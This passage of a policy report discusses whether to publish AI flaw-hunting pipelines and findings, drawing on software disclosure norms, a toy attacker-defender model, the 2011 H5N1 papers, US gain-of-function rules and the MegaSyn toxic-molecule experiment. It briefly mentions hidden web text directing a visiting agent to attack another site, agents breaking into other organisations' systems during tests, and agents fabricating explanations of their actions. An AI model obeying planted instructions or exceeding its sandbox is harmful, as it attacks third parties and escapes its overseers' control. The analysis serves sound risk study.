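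Much AI misuse exploits habits that people can't patch the way they patch software. In one case, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and used it on the phone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, a useful habit that would be very hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does security more harm than good.

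Pipelines that search for software flaws complicate this contrast. They are AI research, but most of their findings are ordinary flaws that can be patched, so the norms of software security suit the findings well. Those norms suit the pipeline less well, because no patch exists for it. For *Claudini*, they fit neither release comfortably, because its findings are also hard to repair. A paper's field is therefore a poor guide to which norm should apply.

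Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a defence offered for several of the 2026 releases, that similar work is already public or soon will be. They write that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good reply to someone who expects a rival to publish next month, since the rival can make the same argument. It is less convincing when similar tools are already public, because nobody can withdraw them and a close copy adds little to what attackers have.

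### How the two releases differ

Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from older hacking tools because they are indeterminate in three ways. An agent's behaviour is indeterminate because the model may act differently on each run and may make up its explanation of an action afterwards. Its impact is indeterminate because its author didn't write it for one target. The number and skill of its users are also indeterminate.

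Older tools had some of these properties. No one can predict what a fuzzer will find, but its output is an inert list of crashes, and serious fuzzing takes equipment that mostly defenders have. Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but these are curated and the user picks the target. Happe and colleagues think that controls in one area can make up for uncertainty in another, but not when behaviour, impact and users all become uncertain together. Their argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it. It is strongest for agents that run on open-weight models, because a company that hosts a model can still vet users and block some targets.

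A published exploit is much more predictable than a pipeline, because it does one thing to one program, while a pipeline keeps making discoveries. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to break into systems. A pipeline can find many flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, when it was using Claude Mythos Preview, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, and defenders who search first can fix some of them. But programmers keep adding code, and a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one missed.

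Coordinated disclosure is hard to apply to a general agent because there is no single vendor to warn. A partial substitute is to run the pipeline on the most important software, report the vulnerabilities it finds, and release the pipeline only after they are fixed. This protects only the programs tested, and only against the pipeline running on models available at the time.

Even with a finding, there isn't always someone to notify. In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) describes keeping a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system to himself for months because he couldn't find anyone there to tell. As a student, he also found that he could alter other students' enrolment at Berkeley, but everyone who had built the system had left the university.

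A pipeline stays useful after the flaws it found are repaired, although its next search of the same program will find fewer. Some findings stay useful after repairs too. Carlini and a colleague once found that more than half of the browser extensions they studied were open to attack. They waited for the developers to repair the individual flaws, then published because the same kind of mistake would keep appearing elsewhere. Like a pipeline, a finding about a whole class of flaws stays useful to both attackers and defenders after every known instance is fixed.

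On the day of release, a finding is usually more dangerous than the pipeline that produced it, because using the pipeline still takes a model, money and time. These obstacles shrink as models let people without security training produce exploits. Happe and colleagues add that such people also miss the ethical instruction that used to come with the training. They contrast this with biological weapons, where the cost of setting up a laboratory keeps many people out, while a commercial language model costs very little to start using.

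A new model can make an old scaffold much more effective. Success rates for Cochise, a hacking agent by Happe and Cito, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared from about November 2025. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best safeguards available, and a user who later connects a newer model that gets around them. They doubt that anyone could fairly blame the toolmaker for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen. But toolmakers can now foresee that models will improve, even if they can't say how, and they should allow for this when deciding whether to release a tool.

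Better models make findings more dangerous too, until someone repairs the flaw. Anthropic's Firefox test suggests that a crash that looks harmless this year may not look harmless next year. Repairing the flaw removes that risk, but later pipelines can sometimes still use the old finding as starting material.

Pipelines can also do harm that their users never intended, whereas an exploit does nothing until someone runs it. A website may contain hidden text that instructs a visiting agent to attack another site. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was being tested on its hacking ability, and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during similar tests. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework covers careless users as well as malicious ones, and the careless may be the larger group for pipelines.

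### A model of the race to repair

Whether faster searching helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how long repairs take. The following model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates this.

Suppose that a program has one flaw that nobody knows about. Attackers find it at a constant rate of *a* per day and defenders at a rate of *d*. After the defenders find it, repair takes *L* days, which is the fix lag. For the attackers to miss their chance, the defenders must find the flaw first, and the probability of that is *d*/(*a* + *d*). The attackers must then go another *L* days without finding it, which has probability *e*^(−*aL*). The chance that attackers find the flaw before its repair is therefore:

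1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × *e*^(−*aL*)

If *a* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.004, attackers searching alone would take 1,000 days on average and defenders 250. With a repair time of 30 days, the attackers' chance is about 22%. If someone then releases a pipeline that makes both sides search ten times faster, the attackers' chance rises to about 41%. The defenders still search four times as fast as the attackers, but the attackers get much more searching done during the 30 days of repair. Cutting the repair time to 7 days lowers the chance to about 25%. Returning it to 22% would require repair to be ten times faster too, taking 3 days.

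Harm depends on how long attackers can exploit the flaw before it is repaired, as well as on the chance of discovery, so that result alone does not settle the case against the release. If *P* is the chance given by the formula, the average time between the attackers' discovery and the repair is 1/*d* + *L* − *P*/*a* days, counting zero whenever the attackers find the flaw after the repair.

| Situation | Attackers find it before repair | Average days they can use it |
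|---|---|---|
| No release, 30-day repair | 22% | 56 |
| Both sides ten times faster, 30-day repair | 41% | 14 |
| Both ten times faster, 7-day repair | 25% | 7 |
| Both ten times faster, 90-day repair | 67% | 48 |
| Only defenders ten times faster, 30-day repair | 5% | 2 |
| Only attackers ten times faster, 30-day repair | 79% | 201 |

If repairs take 30 days, releasing the pipeline nearly doubles the share of flaws that attackers get to use, but it cuts the average time they have to use them by three quarters. Without the pipeline, a flaw that attackers find early can go unnoticed for most of a year. The release therefore looks bad if the worry is an attack that takes minutes, such as the theft of a customer database, and fairly good if it is a spy who stays inside a system for months. The model can't show which of these matters more.

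Several of its assumptions are doubtful, including the one that a release speeds up both sides equally, which is unlikely. Defenders may have private source code and the cooperation of the model's provider, while attackers don't have to check every result or write a careful report. The last two rows of the table show how much this difference matters. Managed access, which gives the tool only to vetted users, is an attempt to speed up only the defenders.

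Repairs are also likely to take longer as reports multiply. cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, is one of the projects that stopped paying for reports. According to Happe and colleagues, the share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% to 5%. Quality then improved, and the maintainers were soon spending hours a day on good reports. If a tenfold rise in discoveries pushed the repair time from 30 days to 90, attackers would find two-thirds of the flaws before they were fixed and have almost as long to use them as they had before the release. Firefox absorbed roughly twenty times its usual number of fixes in a month, but few projects have a staff like Mozilla's.

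The model also treats the two searches as independent, but people who run the same pipeline with the same underlying model will often find the same flaws first, as happened in the Android study by Zhang and colleagues. Who starts first may then matter more than who is faster on average, which favours giving defenders a head start. The model's results are also too optimistic because it assumes that every user installs the repair on the same day, when in practice some take months and some never do.

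By contrast, the harm from publishing a single finding is limited to one flaw and depends largely on how the discoverer discloses it. If the discoverer publishes an exploit without warning anyone, attackers can use it from the first day until the flaw is repaired 30 days later. If the discoverer reports the flaw privately and waits for the repair before publishing, the only danger is that attackers find it independently in the meantime. At the original rate, the chance of that is 1 − *e*^(−*aL*), or about 3%.

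Releasing a pipeline also weakens coordinated disclosure for everyone else's findings, including those of people who had no part in the decision, because attackers become more likely to find a privately reported flaw before it is fixed. If the pipeline makes attackers ten times faster, their chance of finding such a flaw within 30 days rises from 3% to 26%. Over 90 days, the time Carlini gave OpenAI to fix a flaw in ChatGPT, it rises from about 9% to 59%.

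### Findings that nobody can fix

If the flaw cannot be repaired, *L* has no end and attackers are certain to find the flaw eventually. A release can only change when they find it. In the example, the average wait for an independent discovery would fall from 1,000 days to 100. Security experts disagree about whether to publish such a flaw.

Carlini thinks that the harder a flaw is to fix, the stronger the case for publishing it at once. Vendors can repair a flaw in a website, so researchers should give them time to do so before publishing. His extreme example of a hard-to-fix flaw is a method for breaking AES or RSA, two of the foundations of modern encryption. People could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded encrypted files could use the method to read them. He argues that a delay wouldn't protect those files, and that more people would encrypt new files with the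 broken system in the meantime. He would still warn a few of the most important targets first.

Carlini applies the same reasoning to Glaze, a tool that adds faint noise to artists' pictures so that AI companies can't usefully train on them. Once an artist has posted a picture, no later version of Glaze can protect the copies that others have saved. Carlini helped write an attack on Glaze and thought more artists would come to rely on the tool with each day he waited to publish the attack. He wrote the essay in reply to criticism from the professor whose group had made Glaze, so he was defending his own conduct, though that doesn't weaken the argument.

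Shevlane and Dafoe's framework appears to give the opposite answer, because only attackers benefit from a disclosure that defenders can't use. Their clearest example is nuclear engineering in the 1960s. Publishing research on uranium enrichment would have helped countries build bombs but wouldn't have helped anyone build better shelters. They also discuss a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a different system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publication was normal.

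Part of the disagreement comes from the word "fixable", which covers both protecting what is already exposed and preventing further exposure. Nobody can protect the art that is already exposed despite Glaze, but artists can prevent further exposure by no longer relying on the tool. People living under the threat of nuclear weapons can do neither. The master keys fall in between, since a landlord could change the locks, but only slowly and at some expense.

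Carlini's behaviour fits this distinction better than it fits his rule. The flaw in Berkeley's enrolment system was easy to fix in principle, yet he kept quiet about it for four years, long past any normal deadline. Among his reasons were that students couldn't stop using the system and that no other university was likely to adopt it. Publishing the flaw would have helped attackers without helping anyone avoid them. Publishing the flaw in Glaze gave artists a reason to stop using the tool. These cases suggest that the reason to publish an unfixable flaw is that people can act on the news.

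Disagreement remains about harm to what is already exposed. Carlini writes that nearly all of this damage "already has been" done. That isn't quite right for encrypted files, which stay private until somebody knows how to break the encryption. Publishing the method gives it to everyone who has kept a copy of the files, including people who would never have found it themselves. His argument therefore also depends on whether dangerous people would soon have found the method anyway, which is the question of independent discovery in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. This is plausible for Glaze, because the attack was simple and an AI company could save the pictures and wait. It would be less plausible for an attack on AES that only a few mathematicians could devise.

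AI systems make independent discovery more likely. Carlini mentions that, before 2026, another group published the same method for stealing part of a language model a week after he did. In early December of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This closely resembles the example Carlini had chosen. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no patch can remove them, but people can move to newer standards based on different mathematics.

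The companies told the US government first, then announced publicly that the weaknesses existed, but withheld the findings, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They joined the government in urging everyone to move to the newer standards, and brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. This kind of warning achieves much of what Carlini wants from publication, because people can stop using a system without knowing how to break it. Neither the warning nor publishing the attack could protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

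The warning itself creates risks. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. These two methods secure web traffic, online banking and card payments. Defenders needed to hear this, but a hostile laboratory can also learn from it which mathematics to study and that the effort may succeed, so the warning is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Outsiders can't check the claim, but most will believe it because two rival companies and the government agree. Far fewer people would have believed a lone researcher who announced that an artists' tool didn't work but wouldn't show why.

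Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports holding back discoveries while people assess them and prepare, but opposes slowing the research. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She doubts that a few laboratories, or one country, can contain mathematical discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can give people time to move to new standards, and a laboratory that withholds a finding should plan for how others will use that time.

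A warning doesn't work as well for a pipeline. The companies could tell people to stop using certain kinds of encryption because something better was ready, but nobody can tell people to stop using every program that an agent might search. The public is therefore in a position more like that of the Berkeley students than that of the artists who used Glaze. Carlini's other reason for publishing, that developers can learn from a new class of attack, also applies to a pipeline. But developers can learn how quickly agents find flaws, and which kinds they find, from a description and some examples of repaired flaws. They don't need the code, which would let anyone start searching.

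## What did the dispute over gain-of-function research settle about methods and results?

In 2011, two teams made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and biologists had to decide how to publish a finding whose danger had no quick fix. The US government's advisers asked the teams to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, then reversed that advice about three months later. The dispute led to rules about which experiments the US government would pay for, but to no general rule on publication.

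Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed research makes viruses more transmissible or more harmful, often to learn whether they might become so naturally.

### The two flu papers

The virus was H5N1, which was devastating bird populations. Few people had caught it, but more than half of them had died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The virus did not spread between people, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

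In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious in a mammal. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

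Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts with no legal power over journals. In December 2011 it unanimously advised against publishing either in full. NIH (2011), the US medical research agency that had funded the work, announced that the board wanted the general conclusions published but not the "methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who meant harm. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, the board also wanted the authors to say more about the benefits of the research and their safety precautions, and board members described the recommendation as a first.

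In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the two teams presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, and both then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions, question the authors and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once it had some scientific clarifications.

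NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm soon, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. According to MDedge, Fouchier had said in February that his virus spread less easily and was less deadly than the press had suggested. The majority also thought health officials could watch for the mutations in birds, pigs and people, and use them in choosing strains for vaccines. Redaction might also damage the cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on, if other countries saw the United States holding back information they needed.

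The six dissenters read Fouchier's paper as describing viruses that spread through the air between ferrets and seemed as deadly as the original strain. They also doubted the promised benefits, because they thought surveillance was too slow to catch a new transmissible virus before it spread, and natural H5N1 might evolve along a different path from the one in the laboratory. Health officials who focused on the published mutations could miss more important ones.

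The vote depended mainly on two questions of fact: how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, and how soon anyone could use the information to protect people. The majority still asked that the published paper leave out anything that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and it predicted that findings too dangerous to share widely would soon appear. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No misuse of either paper has come to light since, but that is weak evidence about the risk, because misuse would be rare in any case.

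### Was the method or the list of mutations the danger?

The board's own account suggests that it worried mainly about the mutations, although the NIH announcement makes the laboratory methods sound like the main concern. In March 2012 the board wrote that both teams had used "well-known techniques", and that the previous autumn it had feared the specific findings would let others synthesise a strain that spread between mammals. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* is more precise than the original announcement, and describes the advice as a request to remove data that would let someone repeat the experiments or make the same viruses by other means. A person who knew which mutations mattered could make such a virus without having to search for them.

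In the terms used for AI pipelines, the general method was already public and people mainly feared the finding, but the method also carried risk. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board had a secondary worry that other laboratories would try to repeat the experiments and have accidents. By March 2012 it expected laboratories around the world to consider more experiments of this type, and it asked for guidance on whether they should go ahead. Nobody could withdraw the techniques, so the only way to limit their use was to control who ran the experiments.

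Redacting the mutations proved impractical, mostly because too many people had a good reason to see them. The board's chair said the board had never meant to keep the details from those with a legitimate need. But that group included flu researchers, vaccine developers and health officials in every country where the virus was circulating. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, send them the missing pages and stop them from passing the pages on. No system for this existed, and the board said creating one raised complex legal questions. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

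The finding also amounted to a short list of mutations. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the board had changed its mind partly because his team could explain how few mutations the viruses then circulating would need. That is a reason to publish, since it makes surveillance more urgent, but also a reason for caution, since a short list is easier to use and leak. The mutations in Fouchier's virus had all turned up in natural strains already, although never all together, so his paper mainly added the knowledge of which ones to combine.

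Both sides on the board agreed that the government needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. Managed access to AI tools is an attempt at the same thing, with one advantage over a redacted paper. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer's next request, but nobody can withdraw a list of mutations from a scientist who has already read it.

### A toxin published without its sequence

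Withholding worked better two years later. In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from an infant with botulism made what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about forty years. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins, the antibodies doctors use to neutralise particular types, seemed not to work well against this one. The team published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

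Federal laboratories then studied the strain. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, and an existing antitoxin neutralised it, which removed the reason for secrecy. The sequence was public by the end of 2014, and the antitoxin results appeared in a journal the following year.

This resembled coordinated disclosure in software. The team withheld one well-defined item, few people needed it immediately, and there was a clear condition for releasing it. The flu papers had no such condition, because nobody could say what future event would make the mutations safe to publish.

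The case also shows that secrecy can make errors harder to find. The sequence was withheld on the claim that existing antitoxins would fail. That claim was wrong, and withholding the sequence left fewer scientists able to find this out. LaunchSafe's secrecy about its website-hacking agent similarly leaves fewer people able to check its claims. Government laboratories could at least check the botulinum team's claim without making the sequence public.

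### Viruses that nobody had altered

Researchers could leave both the flu mutations and the toxin sequence out of a paper. But Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that for some natural viruses the dangerous information is simply which one to worry about.

His main target was DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched in October 2021. Washington State University led it. Its scientists planned to collect samples in up to a dozen countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, look for thousands of unknown animal viruses, and study which of them might threaten people.

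Esvelt told a US Senate subcommittee in August 2022 that a catalogue of animal viruses is of little use to a terrorist, because nearly all of them are harmless to people and nobody knows which are the exceptions. He objected to laboratory tests that pick out the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic because they would remove that protection. Scientists normally publish viral genomes, and thousands of people have the training to build a virus from a published genome and synthetic DNA. Once researchers had credibly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, all of those people would have access to a weapon. A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, but an attacker could release the virus in many cities at once.

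Supporters of virus discovery expected it to make pandemics less likely. If scientists knew which viruses were close to infecting people, they could begin work on vaccines and tests, and local health workers could watch the communities most exposed to the animals that carried them. The programme would also have trained and equipped laboratories in places where new diseases often appear. Esvelt thought the vaccine benefit was small, because nobody can show that a vaccine protects people against a virus that has not yet infected them.

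Other critics attacked the programme's scientific premise. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in *Nature* that researchers could not predict which animal viruses would cause pandemics, and that money would be better spent on monitoring people for new infections. If they were right, DEEP VZN would have brought little benefit, but the danger Esvelt warned of would also be smaller, since an attacker who relied on its rankings would probably choose a virus that could not cause a pandemic. Better tests would give more help to both vaccine developers and attackers. Whether they did more good than harm would then depend on whether developers could make and distribute a vaccine before an attacker could make the virus.

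USAID ended the programme in 2023, more than three years early, after criticism from biosecurity specialists and members of Congress. Neither side had won the argument about identification. Surveillance of people and animals continued elsewhere, and scientists kept publishing viral genomes.

Esvelt's argument also applies to AI pipelines. A scoring test that reliably picks the dangerous candidates out of a long, mostly harmless list may be the most sensitive part of a project, even if everyone already has the list. The PDF maintainers' test for crashes is an example, although ranking candidates matters less there because a wrong guess sets an attacker back far less in software than in biology.

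### Rules about experiments

The board had suggested in March 2012 that researchers and funders deal with dual-use problems early in a project, before anyone wrote a paper. US policy has mostly followed this advice. Epstein traces the policy's history up to 2024, and the changes since then have been more abrupt.

| Date | Measure | Work it covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins likely to have any of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility | Funders had to weigh the risks and review plans to reduce them |
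| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | Experiments likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Projects had to meet seven criteria and pass a review above the funding agency |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Funding stopped until the government had a new policy |
| 2017 | Rules on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Experiments likely to create a virulent and highly transmissible human pathogen | Each department could resume funding once it had a review process |
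| May 2024 | Combined policy | A broader range of experiments with dangerous pathogens | More studies needed special review |
| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research | Funding stopped again, pending another policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Research with a biological agent that could lead to any of seven dangerous outcomes | A ban on funding the most dangerous work, and outside review for work that might become dangerous |

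The 2013 framework required that the altered virus could have arisen naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it stops researchers from building a pathogen that would never have existed otherwise. Under the same framework, researchers were expected to share their results broadly. By 2017 the government wanted results "responsibly communicated" instead, which allowed researchers to withhold some information. This was one of the few lasting changes to what the rules implied about publication.

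Epstein counts four projects reviewed under the 2017 rules in seven years. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of these respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review.

Those rules also exempted surveillance, including collecting and sequencing samples, and did not count natural viruses as enhanced, however dangerous. So they did not cover Esvelt's worry. A project like DEEP VZN would easily pass the "No Blue Sky" test because its viruses already exist, but in his view the danger comes from telling people which of those viruses could start a pandemic.

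Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) links the overhaul to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work in Wuhan, China, where scientists had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that funded the work, had a shouting match in the Senate over whether it was gain-of-function research. Epstein points out that by the term Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that needed special review under the 2017 rules.

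President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy in May 2025. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH the following month suspended most of the research that met its definition of dangerous and ended support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines for new rules had passed with nothing published.

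The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally came on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade treatment or detection, and bringing back an extinct one. A single independent body must review projects that might produce such an outcome. Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work may fall under the prohibition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

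The policy applies directly only to institutions and researchers that receive or seek federal money, and its drafters acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that the policy's broad categories could obstruct work on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pushed for tighter controls, said the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how agencies applied it (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

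Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to explain how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as a matter to watch and the projects as on hold. American researchers were again waiting to learn which experiments they could do, fourteen years after the flu papers.

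### What the rules leave alone

The 2026 policy controls experiments according to their actual or possible results, meaning the organisms they produce in a laboratory. It does much less to control the publication of information. The plan for a risky project must include safeguards, which may cover information sharing and advance notice to journals. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The policy also counts an information hazard among the harms to society that can make research dangerous. But it gives journals only suggestions, such as that editors "could consider" stricter review of a worrying manuscript.

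The policy restricts computational methods even less. Purely computational research, including building models and software or using them to design new forms of biological agents, is "not prohibited" unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy does apply if scientists then propose to make a dangerous agent that the software designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. A laboratory could therefore publish both a pipeline that designs new viruses and the designs themselves without breaking the ban, as long as it made none of the viruses and no listed party took part.

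The line between designing a virus on a computer and making it in a laboratory is easy to enforce, since officials can inspect a laboratory more easily than a hard drive, and a design alone cannot infect anyone. But it is a poor guide to what should be published, because one person can make a virus that another designed. The policy also does not cover someone who downloads the pipeline and uses private funding.

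Rules based on likely outcomes would also be hard to apply to general search pipelines. Some biologists complained that they could not know a pathogen's properties before creating it. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments can't depend on their results. He is right about a virologist who sets out to make a flu virus airborne, because that researcher knows what success would look like, but someone who builds a flaw-hunting agent has no specific result in mind. The rule would have to cover almost every such agent or almost none, unless it also depended on the agent's targets and the models it could use.

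### Where biology and software part ways

The precedent is least useful for deciding whether to withhold a finding until there is a fix. Unlike a software patch, a vaccine takes months or years to develop and test, and then more time to manufacture and administer. The botulinum team could tie publication to a remedy because an antitoxin might already exist. For most pandemic viruses, waiting for a fix would mean withholding the finding for years, possibly for ever.

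The need for skill and equipment partly makes up for this. A viral genome does nothing until a trained person builds the virus in a laboratory, which will probably require ordering DNA from a company. The government can therefore add a check before the information causes harm. Harvard Medical School notes that from July 2027, NIH will require the institutions it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. An attacker with an open-weight model faces no such check. Even the biological barrier is not permanent. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, warned in an open letter that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and asked Congress to make DNA screening mandatory.

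Flu research also involved fewer people than automated hacking research does. In 2012, 39 flu researchers could halt a line of work by signing a letter, and many of them depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. No comparable group could pause automated hacking research, and a rule tied to federal grants would not cover companies and hobbyists.

A pandemic virus could also do far more harm than most software flaws. The board was willing to restrict information if the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. A deadly flu that spread between people could meet that standard, but most software flaws fall far short of it. Because the losses from these flaws are usually limited, a publisher can accept some misuse in return for many repairs. With a pandemic virus, one mistake may outweigh every benefit, so even a small chance of misuse counts heavily.

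Much of American gain-of-function policy was about laboratory safety rather than publication. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents at government laboratories, not the theft or misuse of a paper. The accidents included the shipment of live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated and the contamination of a mild flu culture with H5N1. A virus can escape from the laboratory that made it even if the work is never published, so biologists have a reason to stop some searches before they begin. A flaw-hunting agent on a properly isolated computer carries less of this risk, though the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 showed that isolation can fail.

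## How have scientists handled software that designs dangerous molecules?

The 2026 US rules barely cover research done only on computers, so developers of molecule-designing software still mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The researchers in the best-known case, from 2022, had no established procedure to follow.

### A drug-discovery program with its aim reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had a program called MegaSyn that proposes molecules for new drugs. The company's researchers had never thought about how people might misuse such software until 2021, when the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on the subject.

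MegaSyn's scoring test normally rewards predicted medical activity and penalises predicted toxicity. For the talk, the researchers made it reward toxicity too. In under six hours on the company's own server, the program produced about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons.

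Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They published the idea, the running time, the number of candidates and a chart of predicted toxicity. They withheld the new molecules and the details of how they set up the search, though the journal's reviewers could see those details. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The authors had already censored themselves, but the editor and reviewers then cut more. A follow-up by the company's team, *AI in drug discovery*, gave further details of the experiment, so the authors evidently didn't regard the first cuts as final.

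The parts that Urbina and colleagues withheld were not especially hard to replace. By their own account, MegaSyn resembled free, open-source software and toxicity data was publicly available, so someone experienced in this kind of modelling could probably have built a rough equivalent. They also acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

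They also published the most reusable part, the idea that changing the scoring turns a search for safe drugs into a search for poisons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research, argues that the danger is how easily someone can redirect the search. On that view, the danger doesn't depend on whether the particular molecules would really have been toxic.

Some readers thought the alarm was overdone. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had plenty of chemical weapons without AI. This is a fair point about how much AI would help an attacker, because someone who wants to poison people is more likely to lack a laboratory, ingredients and skill than a new molecule. The objection is weaker for new substances, because officials control dangerous chemicals partly by listing them, and a new molecule may not be on any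 list.

Ekins came to doubt the decision to publish. After the paper came out, the FBI called the company, which was also invited to speak to the White House and to the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. He credits the paper with getting people to take dual use more seriously, but in his slides he also asks, "should it have even happened?" He now thinks researchers should weigh the benefits and risks before they start such work, and plan in advance whether and how to share the results.

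### From a prediction to a substance

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, and the team didn't check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity scores were predictions from a model trained mostly on pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs. The new molecules were quite different from these, and such models tend to be least reliable on structures unlike those they were trained on. The program rediscovered real nerve agents, so its predictions had some value, but nobody knows how many of the other molecules would be as toxic as predicted.

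MegaSyn's ordinary use gives a sense of how much work remains after the program produces its designs. In *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2*, researchers used it to improve an antiviral drug. It produced 200 designs, and they chose two to make and test. They published all 200, as one would expect for possible medicines. The researchers used the same generator in both projects and decided whether to publish its designs based on what they had used it to find.

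There is a gap between designing a protein and making one that works, too. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They concluded that design software could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it still worked and evaded the screening of DNA orders. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money.

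Design software has kept improving. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released protein models that it said could cut the early search for some drugs to hours or days. Some of the models' designs worked in laboratory tests. Better predictions make a list of designs more useful to anyone who can obtain it.

### An access committee instead of a download

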